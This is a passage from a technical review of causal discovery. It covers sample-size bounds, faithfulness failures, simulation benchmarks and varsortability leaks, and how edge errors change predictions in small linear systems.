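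Remaining variance is a poorer guide to the parents themselves. A candidate set that lacks the parent X_j may contain X_j's other children, which carry information about X_j. Regressing on them can reduce the unexplained variance of X_j to as little as 1/τ, so the gap shrinks from b² to b²/τ. A method that relied on this gap would need on the order of τ²/b⁴ samples. Daskalakis and colleagues use regression coefficients instead. They test a candidate set by adding at most d other earlier variables to it, and reject the set if any added variable gets a coefficient of at least b/2. The standard error of a coefficient is at most about √(τ/n), which falls to b/2 when n = 4τ/b².

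The strength of the edges and the number of children determine which requirement is larger. If every coefficient equals b and the variable with the most children has m of them, the requirement for the parent sets, τ/b², is 1/b² + m. At b = 0.5, this is 4 + m, while the requirement for the ordering, 1/b⁴, is 16. Recovering the parent sets therefore takes more data than recovering the ordering only if some variable has more than 12 children. At b = 1, recovering the parent sets always takes more data.

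Density therefore affects the required sample size through both d, which counts incoming arrows, and τ, which grows with outgoing ones. It also tends to lower b, because a graph with more edges is more likely to contain a very weak one. If coefficient sizes are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the weakest of 100 edges averages about 0.01 and the weakest of 400 about 0.0025. That difference alone would multiply the ordering requirement by about 250.

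### Which of these costs are unavoidable

Daskalakis and colleagues also prove a lower bound. For any method, there is a family of graphs on which it fails at least half the time if n is below a constant times

max(1/b⁴, τ/b²) · log p

Weak edges therefore require more samples because of the problem itself, not because of a flaw in their algorithm. A two-variable graph with the single edge X → Y, coefficient b and equal noise variances shows where 1/b⁴ comes from. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures the average evidence each sample gives for the true model over a rival, is b²/2 when the rival has no edge and b⁴/2 when the rival has the edge reversed. At b = 0.25, finding the direction therefore takes about 16 times as many samples as finding the edge.

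By this calculation, the sample size that Gao and colleagues give as sufficient is too small for weak edges, because it grows only as 1/b² when M is fixed. They also conclude that, with equal variances, learning a directed graph takes no more data than learning an undirected one. This can hold as p and d grow with b fixed, but finding the direction of a weak edge takes extra data.

The upper and lower bounds of Daskalakis and colleagues still differ by a factor of d. Gao and colleagues' lower bound includes d log(p/d)/(M² − 1), but this doesn't close the gap, because Daskalakis and colleagues show that M² − 1 is always at least d·b², which cancels the d. With M fixed, adding parents forces the weakest edge to become weaker, and that could explain the extra samples the bound requires. The 2.6-fold increase from two parents to eight is thus an increase in the sample size known to be enough.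 Neither paper proves that extra parents make a larger sample necessary when b and τ stay the same.

Computing time is a more immediate obstacle. The two-phase algorithm takes on the order of p^(2d+2) steps, or 10¹² for 100 variables with two parents each. A faster version uses the lasso, a regression that shrinks small coefficients to zero. But the sample size proven to be enough for this version grows as d⁴τ³, so going from two parents to eight multiplies it by 256 even if τ doesn't change. The faster version also requires a bound on the variance of every variable.

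Daskalakis and colleagues compared both versions with Gao and colleagues' algorithm on random graphs of 10 to 25 variables, with up to four parents each and coefficients between 0.5 and 1 in absolute value. Up to about 400 samples, Gao and colleagues' algorithm recovered the exact graph more often. With more samples, the new versions did better, and the older algorithm did not converge on the true graph. An algorithm with a better theoretical rate can have a worse constant, and at small n the constant matters more than the rate.

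All these guarantees rest on the strong assumption that the noise variances are equal. Recording one variable in centimetres instead of metres multiplies its noise variance by 10,000 and can put it in the wrong place in the order. Gao and colleagues' results extend to known ratios between the noise variances, but knowledge of those ratios is rarely much easier to justify.

### Independence testing: when paths cancel

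The PC algorithm does not need equal variances. Its guarantees rely instead on strong faithfulness, with the threshold λ applied to partial correlations. Uhler, Raskutti and colleagues (2013), in *Geometry of the Faithfulness Assumption in Causal Inference*, take from Kalisch and Bühlmann's analysis of PC the requirement that λ be of the order

√(k log p / n)

where k is the largest number of neighbours of any variable. Rearranged, n has to be of the order k log p/λ². For 10 variables with at most four neighbours each, this is about 900 when λ is 0.1 and 92,000 when λ is 0.01, leaving out the constant.

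The threshold λ plays a similar role to b, but strong edges don't guarantee a large λ. Uhler and colleagues show this with three variables:

X₁ = ε₁
X₂ = a₁₂X₁ + ε₂
X₃ = a₁₃X₁ + a₂₃X₂ + ε₃

Once X₃ is known, X₁ and X₂ are dependent for two reasons. X₁ has a direct effect a₁₂ on X₂, and both variables affect X₃, so if X₃ is high and X₁ is low, X₂ was probably high. With all noise variances equal to 1, these two sources of dependence cancel exactly when a₁₂ = a₁₃a₂₃.

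Let a₁₃ = a₂₃ = 0.5 and a₁₂ = 0.25. X₁ and X₂ are then independent given X₃, although an arrow joins them. When PC tests for this independence, it deletes the edge unless the test gives a false positive. A larger sample doesn't help, because the true partial correlation is zero. An equal-variance method can recover the graph, but it may need several thousand samples because the variance gap is 0.25² = 0.0625.

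Near-cancellation is almost as bad. If a₁₂ is 0.3 instead of 0.25, the plain correlation between X₁ and X₂ is 0.29, and Fisher's test would detect it 80% of the time with about 93 samples. Given X₃, the partial correlation is only 0.039, and PC needs about 5,300 samples to detect it as reliably and so keep the edge.

Larger graphs have more tests that can go wrong in this way. Three variables have six combinations of a pair and a conditioning set, and ten variables have 11,520. With more edges, fewer of these combinations are true independences, so more partial correlations have to stay above λ. More edges also create more paths between each pair of variables, so their contributions can cancel in more ways.

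Uhler and colleagues turn this into lower bounds on the share of models that fail strong faithfulness, assuming every coefficient is drawn uniformly from −1 to 1. For the three types of graph they analyse, the share is at least 1 − (1 − λ)^h, where h depends on the graph. The bounds for 10 variables are as follows.

| Graph | Edges | h | Failing at λ = 0.001 | Failing at λ = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
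| Tree with all arrows pointing away from one root | 9 | 9 | at least 0.9% | at least 9% |
| Ring, with arrows arranged to avoid a cycle | 10 | 46 | at least 4.5% | at least 37% |
| One cause of eight variables, which all cause a tenth | 16 | 1,032 | at least 64% | over 99.9% |

One extra edge turns the tree into a ring and raises the bound at λ = 0.01 from 9% to 37%. In the last graph, eight parallel paths run from the first variable to the tenth, and h roughly doubles with each variable added.

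The simulations for graphs without a special shape used 10,000 random graphs at each density. With 10 variables and an average of two neighbours each, about 70% of models failed at λ = 0.001, 90% at λ = 0.01 and nearly all at λ = 0.1. The share that failed rose with density. It also rose with the number of variables, even when the average number of neighbours stayed the same.

Some of these failures come from weak edges rather than cancellation. To separate the two, Uhler and colleagues repeated the simulations with every coefficient at least 0.25, 0.5 or 0.75 in absolute value. This helped a great deal in trees, where only one path joins any two variables, so nothing can cancel. It made hardly any difference in dense graphs, so assuming that every effect is strong does little to help PC there.

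These percentages overstate how badly PC does in practice. A model counts as a failure if a single partial correlation is too small, even though PC may then miss only one edge in an otherwise correct graph. PC also runs only some of the tests. When Uhler and colleagues counted only pairs joined by an edge, and conditioning sets no larger than the largest number of neighbours, the share of random graphs that failed fell slightly, mostly among sparse ones. The percentages also depend on drawing the coefficients uniformly. Fewer models would fail if coefficients clustered near −1 and 1, and more if they clustered near zero. How close real systems come to cancelling can't be derived from the geometry and has to be studied empirically.

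Still, p can grow much faster with equal variances, almost exponentially with n. For strong faithfulness to hold in most tree models, p has to grow more slowly than √(n/log n), even if no variable has many neighbours, and for the graph in the last row of the table, more slowly than log n. Penalised likelihood methods don't need strong faithfulness, but their guarantees require a different condition on the coefficients, and Uhler and colleagues leave open how the two conditions compare.

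Discrete data need a similar assumption. *On the Sample Complexity of Causal Discovery* (Wadhwa and Dong, 2021) assumes that every dependence exceeds a known minimum and bounds the number of samples needed for each independence test. Once the conditioning set is large enough, the bound grows with the number of value combinations the conditioning variables can take, but less than proportionally. Denser graphs require larger conditioning sets, so they increase both the number of tests and the samples needed for each one.

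### Feedback loops, binary data and counts

Two papers from 2026 extend these guarantees beyond acyclic linear Gaussian models. Oh, Han and Park (2026), in *The Statistical Cost of Causal Discovery with Feedback*, study linear systems with loops and non-Gaussian noise. They don't try to recover every arrow. Their target is the set of feedback groups, in which every variable affects every other directly or indirectly, together with the edges between groups. In the worst case, any method needs samples of the order

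s log(ep/s) + d log(ep/d)

where s is the size of the largest group, e is about 2.718, and d is now the largest number of parents that any group has outside itself. With p = 100 and d = 2, raising s from 1 (no feedback) to 4 increases the total by about 70%. The cost of finding the groups remains even if no edges run between them.

Without feedback, this again reduces to the order of d log(p/d), so that rate also arises outside the equal-variance setting. The lower bound does include d here, but Oh and colleagues derive it from hard cases whose coefficients they scale down to limit the information in each sample. The bound therefore doesn't separate the effect of more parents on the number of samples needed from the effect of weaker edges.

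Their algorithm matches the bound's dependence on p, s and d, provided that wrong groups and wrong parent sets can be detected from the data. This condition can fail when feedback is weak. As the two coefficients in a loop between two variables shrink towards zero, the data become harder to distinguish from data on two unconnected variables, but the two variables still belong in one group. In simulations with 50 variables and at most one outside parent per group, the algorithm recovered the target in all 20 runs with 384 samples when the loops were separate, and with 512 when they overlapped. With up to two outside parents, it needed 512 and 768 samples, respectively. The algorithm doesn't identify the edges inside a group, so its output alone isn't enough to predict how an intervention on one member affects the others.

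In *Nonasymptotic causal structure learning in generalized linear DAGs with continuous optimization*, Deng, Lee and Aragam (2026) cover models that regress each variable on its parents, using logistic regression for binary variables and Poisson regression for counts. Their method minimises a penalised likelihood over all acyclic graphs. It targets the sparsest graph that could have produced the distribution, which may not be the true graph. They prove that, with high probability, every global minimum has a variable order consistent with such a graph, and they bound the error in the coefficients.

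The guarantee requires a sample size of order p⁴, up to logarithms, where p is the number of variables. Ignoring constants, that is 10,000 samples for 10 variables and 100 million for 100. The weakest coefficient must also be at least of order p²/√n, where n is the sample size. Unlike the bounds for linear models, this one does not improve for sparse graphs, because the analysis allows every variable to be a parent of any other. The bound is only a sufficient condition, and the paper's simulations gave useful graphs with far fewer samples. The guarantee also applies only to the global minimum, which gradient-based software may not find.

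Denser graphs were harder to recover in their simulations, although density doesn't appear in the rate. On logistic models with 10 variables, raising the density parameter of the random graphs from 1 to 4 increased the average structural Hamming distance from 2.3 to 16.7. Random guesses with the same number of edges scored 16.9 and 33.5, so the method's error rose from about a seventh of the guessing error to about half.

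### When density helps

So far density has increased the number of samples needed or left it unchanged, but with interventions it can make the directions of edges easier to learn. *Theoretical Guarantees for Causal Discovery on Large Random Graphs* (2025) considers experiments that each intervene on one randomly chosen variable. An intervention on Y settles the direction of X → Y, because X doesn't change. An intervention on another cause of Y also settles it if Y changes and X doesn't, because if Y caused X, the effect would have passed on to X. In a dense random graph, Y has many causes that it doesn't share with X, so there is a good chance that an experiment intervenes on one of them.

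Let r be the probability that a variable gets an intervention and u the probability of an edge between any two variables. The expected share of true edges that point the wrong way is then at most about

2(1 − r)² / (r u p)

With r = 0.5 and u = 0.2, this is about 5% for 100 variables and 0.5% for 1,000, and the share approaches zero as the graph grows. In sparse graphs, where the average number of neighbours stays fixed, the share can stay above zero. With r = 0.5, the bound for very large graphs is 18% with an average of one edge per variable, 14% with two and 9% with four. More edges lower the bound in both settings.

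In the dense case, the share of wrong arrows falls as the graph grows because the number of edges grows with p² while the bound on wrong arrows grows with p. The number of wrong arrows can still rise, since at r = 0.5 the bound allows one for every two variables, however large the graph is. If those arrows point into or out of the variable someone wants to predict, the prediction can be poor even when the overall error rate is tiny.

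The theorem assumes that the analyst knows the observational and interventional distributions exactly, and that each intervention shifts the variables it affects by more than a threshold ε and all others by less. The assumption about shifts allows for some hidden common causes, which PC's standard guarantee rules out. The theorem also assumes that the search finds the best score over all orderings of the variables, which no known algorithm is guaranteed to do in polynomial time. With finite data, a dense graph could still need more samples to detect the shifts, and the theorem does not bound how many.

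### Exact recovery and useful prediction

Most of these theorems count a graph as a failure if a single edge is wrong. That is stricter than prediction requires. The edges that increase the required sample size most are often the ones that affect predictions least. For example, omitting an edge X → Y with coefficient b = 0.05 changes the predicted effect of a one-unit increase in X on Y by only 0.05. If X and the noise in Y both have variance 1, leaving X out of a prediction of Y raises the mean squared error from 1 to 1.0025. But with equal noise variances, the sample size required to find the ordering is 10,000 times as large for b = 0.05 as for b = 0.5.

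*Optimal estimation of Gaussian (poly)trees* (Wang, Tai and colleagues, 2024) compares the sample sizes needed to estimate a distribution and to recover its structure, for Gaussian models on trees. If the data come from such a tree, estimating their joint distribution to within a Kullback–Leibler divergence of ε takes on the order of p/ε samples, up to logarithmic factors, and doesn't require faithfulness. Recovering the tree's Markov equivalence class requires a form of faithfulness and on the order of (log p)/c² samples, where c measures how far the relevant dependences stay from zero. Reducing c from 0.1 to 0.01 multiplies the sample needed for the structure by 100 but doesn't change the sample needed for the distribution.

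But a good estimate of the joint distribution is enough only for predicting undisturbed data, because it can leave the direction of the arrows undetermined. Strong edges can also go missing. In the cancelling example, PC drops an arrow with a coefficient of 0.25, so predictions of the effect of X₁ on X₂ from the resulting graph would miss a direct effect, however many samples were used.

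## Measured accuracy as samples and edges vary

Simulations can measure how many edges a method gets wrong with, say, 1,000 samples, which the theorems don't predict. The researcher first draws a true graph, then simulates data from it and compares the learned graph with the true one. But the result also depends on how the simulator generates data and how the accuracy score treats sparse and dense graphs, and either can make a poor method look good.

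### Searching every graph on five variables

A method can return the wrong graph because the sample is too small, its search stopped at a poor candidate, or its model can't represent the true mechanisms. In *Since Faithfulness Fails*, Olko, Gajewski and colleagues (2025) designed an experiment to remove the last two causes as far as possible. They generated 90 datasets from random graphs with five variables and five edges on average. They computed each variable from its parents using a small neural network with random weights, then added Gaussian noise.

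The learner used networks of the same size as the generator's. Olko and colleagues trained a separate network for each variable and each of its 16 possible parent sets, repeated the training three times and averaged the fits. Five variables allow only 29,281 acyclic graphs, so they could score every one:

S(G) = Σ_i −ln f_i(X_i given its parents in G) + γ × (number of edges in G)

Here f_i is the fitted density, γ is a fixed penalty, and the graph with the lowest score is selected. Because the data were observational, errors were measured between equivalence classes.

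The search recovered the right class for 6 of the 90 datasets with 80 samples, 26 with 250, 34 with 2,500 and 35 with 8,000. The average error fell from about 4 edges in very small samples to just under 2 at 2,500, and then stopped falling. Since 35 datasets had no errors at 8,000 samples, the other 55 averaged about three errors each.

Olko and colleagues report an average of about 8.4 edges in the true classes, which would mean that almost a quarter of the edges are wrong. But graphs sampled with five expected edges should not average 8.4, so that figure probably counts each undirected edge twice. If the error count includes each undirected edge only once, the share of wrong edges is closer to 40%.

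On ten more datasets, they trained each network 29 times and counted the graphs that scored significantly better than the best graph in the true class. The average count was 45.5 at 800 samples, 7.1 at 2,500 and 1.3 at 8,000. The significance test covers only the randomness of training, so these wrong graphs did fit the sample better, and a more thorough search would not have helped.

The edge penalty may explain part of the plateau. Olko and colleagues chose a penalty of γ = 0.3 from three candidates. If their score averages the log-likelihood over samples, as the size of the reported values suggests, an edge that improves the fit by less than 0.3 per sample is left out however large the sample is. A linear Gaussian edge would then be left out if its partial correlation were below 0.67.

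### How strong the weakest dependence is

Olko and colleagues attribute the failures mainly to violations of strong faithfulness, which requires every dependence implied by the graph to exceed λ. To measure λ in nonlinear data, they compute the partial Spearman correlation, which uses ranks instead of raw values, for every pair of variables and every conditioning set. Five variables give 80 such combinations. A cut-off t then divides them into independences (below t) and dependences (above t). Their estimate of λ is the cut-off that agrees best with the true graph, as measured by the F1 score:

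F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Here precision is the share of claimed independences that are real, and recall is the share of real independences found using the cut-off. Calculating them requires the true graph, so an analyst can use them to diagnose a simulation but not to judge whether a real dataset is large enough.

Datasets that needed 20 samples had an estimated λ of around 0.2, with wide variation. Those that needed 8,000 all had an estimated λ below 0.05. This fits the Fisher test described earlier, which needs about 3,140 samples to detect a correlation of 0.05 reliably and about 8,700 for 0.03. In a separate set of 90 five-variable models, 49 had an estimated λ below 0.03, and 22 of those were below 0.01. The Fisher test would need about 78,500 samples to detect a correlation of 0.01 reliably.

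The estimate is least reliable where recovery is hardest. Over repeated datasets of 10,000 samples, its standard deviation was 11% of its value when λ was above 0.1 but 70% when λ was below 0.01. Rank correlation also misses U-shaped relationships, which a neural network could detect, so a low estimate doesn't always mean the graph is hard to recover.

Larger and denser graphs had a smaller λ, as Uhler and colleagues had shown for linear models. Even among sparse graphs on six variables, only about half of the models had a λ above 0.03, and about a fifth had one above 0.1.

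### Four neural methods on larger graphs

Graphs on 30 variables are too many to score individually, so practical methods search and fit at the same time. Olko and colleagues tested four methods that adjust a continuous representation of the graph by gradient descent. DCDI and SDCD each return a single graph, while DiBS and BayesDAG each return a probability distribution over graphs. They scored each distribution by its average error. They tuned all four methods identically and ran each on 30 graphs of every size. The table gives SHD between equivalence classes, with F1 for edges in brackets.

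| Method | 5 variables | 10 variables | 30 variables |
|---|---|---|---|
| DCDI | 5.7 (0.60) | 16.9 (0.52) | 45.9 (0.73) |
| BayesDAG | 3.9 (0.78) | 18.3 (0.56) | 51.7 (0.59) |
| DiBS | 2.6 (0.85) | 16.9 (0.61) | 68.0 (0.23) |
| SDCD | 5.4 (0.60) | 20.9 (0.54) | 62.8 (0.55) |

The expected degree was 1 for the smallest graphs and 2 for the others. Olko and colleagues conclude that all the methods get more than half of the edges wrong, which is hard to reconcile with F1 scores of 0.85 and 0.73. SHD can also worsen while F1 improves. Between 10 and 30 variables, DCDI's SHD nearly triples, but so does the number of true edges, and its F1 rises.

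When the sample size was varied from 20 to 8,000 on the ten-variable graphs, DCDI improved up to 250 samples and DiBS up to about 800, and both then levelled off. BayesDAG improved little at any sample size. SDCD did badly on small samples and began to improve only above 250, but it did not catch up with DCDI. Larger networks made no consistent difference.

Across 90 ten-variable datasets of 8,000 samples each, errors tended to be fewer when the estimated λ was higher (rank correlation −0.46), but this leaves most of the variation unexplained. Some of the correlation may reflect edge counts, because graphs with more edges tend to have a smaller λ and more edges to get wrong.

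The exhaustive search by Olko and colleagues supports only the claim that observational samples of a few thousand often can't identify even a five-variable graph of this kind. They conclude more broadly that neural causal discovery has reached a fundamental limit and needs a new paradigm. All their data came from randomly initialised networks, and they say that interventional data might remove the need for faithfulness.

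### Earlier curves for pretrained networks

AVICI and CSIvA, both from 2022, are networks trained in advance on simulated systems, and their published tests include interventions. Lorch and colleagues measured AVICI's accuracy by the area under the precision-recall curve, which summarises accuracy over all cut-offs. On systems like those in training, accuracy rose with the number of samples n, by smaller and smaller amounts, and fell smoothly as the number of variables p grew. Both trends continued beyond the 200 samples and 50 variables used in training.

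These curves describe a network tested on the same kind of simulated systems it was trained on. With 30 variables and nonlinear mechanisms, AVICI scored 0.97 on such matched systems and 0.65 when the graphs, mechanisms and noise all differed from those in training. Its average SID rose from 65 to 222, out of a possible 870.

Under the same kind of mismatch, and with 1,000 samples, AVICI still did better than the older methods on linear and nonlinear data. When the data included interventions, its F1 on nonlinear data was 0.71, against 0.41 for DCDI and 0.34 for GIES. On simulated gene-expression data without interventions, its F1 was 0.000 because almost none of its edge probabilities reached the cut-off of 0.5, yet those probabilities ranked true edges above false ones better than chance.

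Ke and colleagues tested CSIvA on discrete systems with ten variables, using 100 to 1,500 samples. Errors fell as the sample grew to 1,000 on the sparser graphs, and fell slightly further at 1,500 on graphs with twice as many edges. In a test with 15 variables and the sample fixed at 1,000, errors fell almost steadily as the share of interventional samples rose from zero to 100%.

### What a score needs to beat

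An SHD of 17 is hard to interpret without a baseline. Ke and colleagues tested methods on data simulated from a well-known protein-signalling network with 11 variables and 17 edges. A graph with no edges has an SHD of 17 on this network because it misses every edge. GES did worse than that, with 19 errors, as did DCDI, with 33, and NOTEARS, a widely used gradient-based method for linear systems, with 22. CSIvA made 5 or 6 errors, depending on its training data.

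Researchers use several baselines besides the blank graph:

- *Score matching through the roof* (2024) draws a random graph with the same edge probability as the true one.
- *Assumption violations in causal discovery and the robustness of score matching* (2023) puts the variables in a random order and keeps each possible forward edge with probability one half.
- Mazaheri, Gordon and colleagues, in *Causal Discovery in Mixtures of Populations*, link every pair of variables.

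For ten variables, which form 45 pairs, counting gives each baseline's expected SHD if a reversed edge counts as one error and each guessed direction is right half the time.

| Baseline | 10 true edges | 20 true edges | 40 true edges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blank graph | 10 | 20 | 40 |
| Random graph, matched density | 16.7 | 26.7 | 26.7 |
| Random order, half the edges | 25 | 27.5 | 32.5 |
| Every pair linked, random order | 40 | 35 | 25 |

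A method that scores 15 on the sparsest graphs beats every random baseline but does worse than an empty graph. On the densest graphs, linking every pair is the hardest baseline to beat. F1 has a similar problem. If direction is ignored, linking every pair gives an F1 of 0.36 with 10 true edges, 0.62 with 20 and 0.94 with 40. The ten-variable graphs in Olko and colleagues' benchmark probably have about 20 edges, so F1 scores of 0.52 to 0.61 on them may be little better than this baseline, although their F1 takes direction into account.

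Mazaheri and colleagues show how this can mislead. They simulated seven binary variables with a hidden cause shared by all seven, and gave 10,000 samples to PC and to FCI, a relative of PC that allows for some hidden causes. Both algorithms returned between about 14 and 20 of the 21 possible edges, regardless of how many were real. At the lowest density, they returned about 20 edges when fewer than two existed. Their accuracy rose with density mainly because the true graphs became more like the dense graphs the algorithms returned.

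Deng and colleagues use a stricter control. For each dataset, they draw a random graph with the same number of edges as the learned graph and report how often the random graph scores at least as well. A method has to put edges in the right places to beat this control, however many it returns.

### Variances that reveal the causal order

Even when a method scores better than every random graph, its accuracy may come from a quirk of the simulator. In *Beware of the Simulated DAG!*, Reisach, Seiler and Weichwald (2021) found such a quirk in the standard linear benchmarks. In most simulated systems, variance rises from causes to effects because each variable inherits variance from its causes and adds its own noise.

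Methods that minimise squared error can infer different causal directions when a variable's scale changes. Suppose A has variance 1 and B is A plus independent noise of variance 1, so that B has variance 2. The total squared error of a graph is the variance of the variable without a parent plus the unexplained variance of the other. This is 1 + 1 = 2 for A → B and 2 + 0.5 = 2.5 for B → A, so least squares correctly chooses A → B. Recording A in millimetres instead of centimetres raises its variance to 100. The totals become 101 for A → B and 52 for B → A, so least squares chooses the wrong direction.

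Reisach and colleagues measure the leak with varsortability, the share of directed paths that lead from a lower-variance variable to a higher-variance one. At a value of 1, sorting the variables by variance recovers the whole causal order, while 0.5 is chance level. Varsortability averaged above 0.94 in their linear simulations and above 0.71 in common nonlinear ones. It was 0.57 in a real protein-signalling dataset.

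To measure how much this leak helps, they built a deliberately naive method. It sorts the variables by variance, then uses the lasso to regress each on those before it. On linear graphs with 50 variables, 100 edges and 1,000 samples, it matched NOTEARS and GOLEM, a similar gradient-based method. When they standardised the data to give every variable a variance of 1, the naive method did no better than a random ordering, and NOTEARS became far worse. The gradient-based methods recovered neither the true graph nor its equivalence class on standardised data. PC doesn't depend on the scale of the data, so it doesn't have this problem.

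Standardising the variables removes only part of the leaked information about causal direction. In a chain of four variables where every coefficient and noise variance is 1, the variances are 1, 2, 3 and 4, and the correlations between neighbours are 0.71, 0.82 and 0.87. Standardising doesn't change these correlations, which rise along the causal direction. Anyone who knows how the simulator works can therefore orient the chain better than chance, even though it is Markov equivalent to its reverse.

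### Violated assumptions on raw and standardised data

*The Robustness of Differentiable Causal Discovery in Misspecified Scenarios* (Yi, He and colleagues, 2025) evaluates twelve methods on more than 2,400 simulated datasets that break eight common assumptions. Differentiable methods, such as NOTEARS, search by gradient descent. The table gives SHD and then SID, averaged over ten linear datasets, each with 10 variables, about 20 edges and 2,000 samples. The last column shows results for the variance-sorting method of Reisach and colleagues.

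| Violation | Random graph | PC | NOTEARS | Variance sorting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25.6 / 57.9 | 12.4 / 40.9 | 1.5 / 1.8 | 11.2 / 8.4 |
| Hidden common causes | 27.9 / 67.8 | 18.1 / 58.1 | 8.5 / 9.5 | 17.6 / 12.6 |
| Measurement error | 25.9 / 60.4 | 19.4 / 48.0 | 12.5 / 19.6 | 19.6 / 11.4 |
| Autoregressive effects | 27.9 / 62.0 | 14.5 / 44.8 | 12.2 / 27.5 | 18.8 / 16.5 |
| Noise level differs between groups | 26.3 / 57.7 | 13.8 / 47.5 | 5.5 / 5.4 | 17.9 / 8.6 |
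| Cancelling paths | 26.1 / 60.7 | 13.9 / 40.6 | 2.7 / 3.1 | 12.4 / 13.5 |
| Missing values | 27.5 / 63.1 | 13.0 / 44.8 | 2.3 / 6.4 | 7.3 / 9.3 |
| Nonlinear mechanisms | 28.3 / 63.6 | 17.1 / 64.9 | 19.0 / 58.3 | 15.6 / 39.0 |
| Standardised data | 26.7 / 64.0 | 12.4 / 40.9 | 18.0 / 60.5 | 30.7 / 54.5 |

Yi and colleagues conclude that differentiable methods are robust to every common violation of model assumptions except a change of scale. That exception weakens much of their conclusion, because the other violations mostly leave the variance pattern in place. Under measurement error and autoregressive effects, sorting variables by variance gave a lower SID than NOTEARS, meaning that it got more interventional distributions right.

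On standardised data, NOTEARS has a better SHD than a random graph, but an empty graph would score about 20, and the SID of NOTEARS is close to that of a random graph. Some loss of accuracy is unavoidable because standardising hides the equal noise variances that identify the full graph. Standardising doesn't reduce PC's accuracy, but Yi and colleagues assume that PC correctly orients every edge it leaves undirected.

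The robustness to missing values largely follows from the test's design. The simulator deleted values completely at random, and Yi and colleagues then removed the incomplete records and kept the sample size the same, which leaves an ordinary complete dataset. They also chose the best settings for each method on each dataset, which an analyst without the true graph can't do.

Scale affected nonlinear methods less consistently. Standardising the data raised the SHD of NOTEARS-MLP, a neural version of NOTEARS, from 12.4 to 16.1, but lowered the SHD of GraN-DAG, another neural method, from 12.7 to 10.0. CAM, which models each variable as a sum of smooth functions of its parents, stayed at 4.7. However, CAM's assumptions suited that simulator, and its SHD was 12.4 on data generated by neural networks.

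Yi and colleagues cite a 2024 result that a suitable loss function makes linear differentiable methods insensitive to scale. They also tested a newer sorting method from Reisach's group, which orders variables by how well the others predict them. Its SID was 32.4 on both raw and standardised data, close to GES's 32.0, so standardised benchmarks still need a sorting baseline.

### Which trends survive

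The finding that larger samples help holds up best against these objections, because adding data for the same graphs changes neither the number of true edges nor the baselines. Accuracy rose with sample size and then levelled off for the exhaustive search, AVICI and CSIvA, though some of the practical neural methods barely improved. The sample size at which accuracy levels off generalizes much less well, since it depends on the strength of the simulated edges and on any leak the method can use.

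Separating the effects of size and density requires dividing the number of errors by the number of true edges. The table gives CSIvA's raw number of errors, with errors per true edge in brackets. CSIvA had 1,500 samples in every case, mostly from interventions. A reversed edge counts as two errors. Ke and colleagues' ER-1 and ER-2 graphs have half an edge and one edge per variable, respectively.

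| Type of data | 30 variables, 15 edges | 30 variables, 30 edges | 80 variables, 40 edges | 80 variables, 80 edges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 1.8 (0.12) | 5.6 (0.19) | 9.8 (0.25) | 19.6 (0.25) |
| Nonlinear, additive noise | 0.7 (0.05) | 2.1 (0.07) | 4.3 (0.11) | 10.6 (0.13) |
| Discrete, random probability tables | 2.9 (0.19) | 6.5 (0.22) | 23.1 (0.58) | 56.3 (0.70) |
| Discrete, neural network | 8.0 (0.53) | 15.6 (0.52) | 28.6 (0.72) | 52.3 (0.65) |

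Increasing the number of variables from 30 to 80 raised the error per true edge by a factor of 1.3 to 3.2 in every row and at both densities. Together with AVICI's curves, this is fairly strong evidence that accuracy falls as graphs get larger when n is fixed, although DCDI's higher F1 on 30 variables is an exception.

The evidence for an effect of density is weaker. Doubling the number of edges multiplied the raw errors by about two or more in almost every case, but the error per edge rose in some rows, stayed level in one and fell slightly in another. The effect also depended on the density of the training graphs. On seven-variable discrete graphs, CSIvA trained on the sparsest graphs made 0.34 errors per true edge at that density and 0.48 on graphs three times as dense. When Ke and colleagues trained it on graphs of the middle density, it made about 0.26 errors per true edge at all three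 densities.

Benchmarks on raw data can also understate how much harder dense graphs are to learn, because the variables' variances can reveal their causal order. In Reisach and colleagues' nonlinear simulations, varsortability, which measures how well the order of the variances matches the causal order, rose from 0.87 to 0.95 as the graphs went from one edge per variable to four. Methods that exploit scale therefore have more information about causal order on dense graphs, an advantage they would lose if the variables' units were arbitrary.

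## How a missing, extra or reversed edge changes a prediction

Two learned graphs can have the same number of wrong edges and still lead to very different predictions. How much an edge error affects a prediction depends on where the edge is, which variable someone intervenes on, and how the analyst computes the prediction from the graph. Two small linear systems cover the main cases. In both, every coefficient is 1, and every variable has its own independent noise with variance 1. We first assume that the analyst fits the coefficients to unlimited data collected without interventions, so that only the graph can be wrong.

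### Predicting a value from the wrong parents

The first system is the earlier chain X → Y → Z, and the task is to predict Y from its parents in the learned graph. The table gives the mean squared error on undisturbed data, on data where an experimenter sets Z at random, keeping its original mean of 0 and variance of 3, and on data generated under do(X = 3).

| Learned parents of Y | Mistake in the graph | Undisturbed | Z randomised | do(X = 3) |
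|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | None | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| X and Z | Y → Z reversed | 0.5 | 2 | 0.5 |
| None | X → Y missing or reversed | 2 | 2 | 10 |
| Z | Both edges reversed | 0.67 | 3.33 | 1.56 |

With the correct parent, X, the mean squared error is always 1, the variance of the noise in Y. Wrongly adding the child Z as a parent changes the prediction to (X + Z)/2. On undisturbed data, this prediction misses Y by (ε_Y − ε_Z)/2, which has variance 0.5. When Z is set at random, it misses by X/2 + ε_Y − Z/2, which has variance 0.25 + 1 + 0.75 = 2.

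If a fraction q of the test cases have a randomised Z, the wrong model's average error is 0.5 + 1.5q, which is lower than the correct model's when q is below one third. The break-even point depends on how far the intervention moves Z. Under do(Z = z), the wrong model's error is 1.25 + z²/4, so its average error is lower than the correct model's if q is below 2/(3 + z²). This threshold is two thirds for z = 0 and one sixth for z = 3. The wrong graph can therefore have a lower error on a test set with few or mild interventions.

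The effect of including the child Z also depends on how strongly Y influences it. If the coefficient from Y to Z were 0.1 instead of 1, including Z would lower the error by about 1% on undisturbed data and raise it by about 1% when Z is set at random.

If the graph omits the edge from the true parent, X, to Y, the model predicts the average of Y, which is 0, in every case. Its error is already 2 on undisturbed data, and under do(X = x) it is 1 + x², which grows without limit as x moves away from 0. But if an experimenter randomises X at its old variance of 1, the average error stays at 2. Interventions increase the error only if they push X beyond its usual range.

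An edge error can also leave a prediction unchanged. If the learned graph omits Y → Z, the prediction of Y from its parents stays the same, but the prediction of Z gets worse.

### Predicting an effect with a missing edge

The second system has a common cause C:

C = ε_C
X = C + ε_X
Y = C + X + ε_Y

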